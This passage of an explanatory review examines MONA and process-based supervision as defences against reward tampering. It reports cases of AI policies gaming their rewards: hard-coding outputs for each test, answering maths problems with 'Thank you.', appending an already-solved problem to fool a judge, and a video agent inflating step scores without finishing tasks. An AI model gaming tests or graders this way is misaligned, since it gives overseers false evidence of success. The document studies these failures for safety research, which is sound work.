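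MONA can't use some of the step labels that are easiest to produce. Farquhar and colleagues list *Math-Shepherd* among the methods it rules out, because Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels depend on outcomes. This restriction hardly matters for arithmetic, where a worked solution can't change the answer key, but it matters more for agents whose actions can affect the people or programs that judge the result.

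An overseer's predictions don't have to be perfect. In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval scores. With a lot of noise, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do the task well, but with the right planning horizon it still succeeded without tampering.

### Pleasing a step grader

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming environment, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. A penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this, but any step grader can make mistakes that a policy learns to exploit.

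A learned grader learns features that distinguish good steps from bad ones in its training data. Some of these features, such as a tidy layout or confident phrasing, may accompany good steps without making them good. Training reinforces the ways of writing that score well, so the policy may come to produce more of these features without reasoning any better.

Small policies have found crude ways to earn reward without solving the problem. *Stop Summation* describes a policy that began to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, a policy attempted the assigned problem and then added another that was already solved. The judge gave the whole answer full marks even though the policy had failed the assigned problem.

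In 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported that the step scores of a video-editing agent they trained kept rising after the 30th update while its outcome reward fell. The agent continued to gather evidence with its tools but often stopped before committing to a final result. Looking at more footage is usually a reasonable step, so a grader can approve each instance without noticing that the agent has not finished the task.

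Zhao and colleagues solved this by reducing the weight of the step scores to zero. The agent then averaged 0.568 on the three shorter types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained on outcomes alone. But training then ends purely on outcomes, which MONA is meant to avoid, so protecting a policy from a bad step grader in this way can bring back the incentive to tamper with the outcome.

A grader that writes prose can have the same problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that a grader rewarded for matching human critiques eventually repeated the same criticisms while its verdicts got worse.

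A reader of the blog post on MONA asked whether agents would learn to impress their judges instead of doing useful work. One of the researchers replied that a weak agent was unlikely to fool an overseer consistently. For example, if an agent should be booking a restaurant table and the overseer mistakenly approves a click on the menu, the overseer can approve going back at the next step. This reply is plausible when a person oversees a weak agent, but it is less reassuring when the overseer is a model, since the policy that fooled Rahman and colleagues' judge had only 7 billion parameters.

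### Whether safety costs performance

An alignment tax is the performance lost by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues argue that step supervision has a negative alignment tax, because their PRM chose correct solutions more often than their ORM did. If they are right, even developers who don't care about safety would have a reason to adopt step supervision.

Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy on step rewards, so their study can't show how well such a policy performs or whether it is safer. They also say they don't know how far their result extends beyond mathematics.

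Mathematics is probably a favourable case because wrong steps there rarely lead to right answers, so rewarding good steps and rewarding good answers encourage much the same behaviour. Uesato and colleagues point out that in other areas bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. A method that discourages manipulation will then score lower on that measure.

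Whether MONA does worse than ordinary training depends on the measure, because a lower reward can mean better work when the reward is flawed. In the loan environment, MONA earned much less reward, but the difference came from ordinary training's use of nationality, which the designers didn't want. In the programming environment, MONA scored worse on the agent's own tests but better on independent ones.

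MONA can still miss good strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have difficulty finding such a move, because an overseer wouldn't have approved of it in advance. They prove that MONA can find the best possible policy if the approval scores are ideal, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the scores accurately reflect how well the expert would do from each state. Neither result shows how well it works with realistic overseers. In 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, and recommended it for future systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate.

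Heath tried a more realistic overseer in the grid world by replacing the ideal approval scores with the predictions of simple trained classifiers. The best version never tampered, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the classifiers may not be the main cause of the low rate. The lack of tampering is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has few chances to tamper.

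Outside mathematics, step feedback usually worked best when combined with outcome rewards, but this combination doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. The evidence for a negative alignment tax and the evidence for resistance to tampering therefore concern different kinds of training.

### Whether training on critiques is process-based

ILF's developers describe its training as process-based. They reason that critiques shape the refinements, and the refinements determine what the model learns at each update. They contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model can increase its reward in any way that works.

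The "steps" in this argument are updates to the model's weights, not steps of reasoning. Ought, a research organisation that promoted process-based systems, defines them as systems in which people can understand how a task is divided up and someone directly supervises the reasoning steps. An outcome-based system learns from supervision of its final results. The term "process-based" has confused specialists too. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* mentions that it took a 7,000-word discussion to clear up what one advocate meant by it.

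Suppose a critic sees only the final answer to the pens problem, 5, and writes, "This is too low, because the packs hold 24 pens." A refiner then writes a new solution that ends in 19. If nobody reads its steps, a faulty solution such as "4 + 6 = 24; 24 - 5 = 19" is as acceptable as a correct one. The critique shaped every token of the training target, but this is outcome-based supervision by Ought's definition.

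A critic who reads the reasoning as well as the answer can point out a faulty step, for example by writing, "You added the packs to the pens." This makes the feedback process-based, at least for that step. The refiner may still introduce new mistakes, which the critic won't see unless someone sends the refinement back. In the ILF code study, the critiques could address the process, but the unit tests that selected the refinements checked only the outcome.

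ILF's developers have a point that imitating a chosen text gives the policy less opportunity to exploit a grader than thousands of updates towards a higher score. This is a possible safety advantage, but it comes from imitation and doesn't require anyone to supervise the reasoning. Choosing the best of several refinements brings back some of that opportunity, since the chosen one may only appear to follow the critique.

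Even detailed critiques of individual actions may not remove the incentive to tamper. In the agent experiments by Yeo and colleagues, the model wrote corrections after reading the full record of a failed attempt, so the feedback depended on what the actions had led to. A critic who knows that an action led to a high user rating may praise it for that reason, even if it worked by manipulating the user. To meet MONA's conditions, the critic would have to judge each action before seeing its consequences, and training couldn't give the action credit for later rewards. Prose critiques could meet both conditions, but the critic would lose the hindsight that helps identify which action caused a failure.
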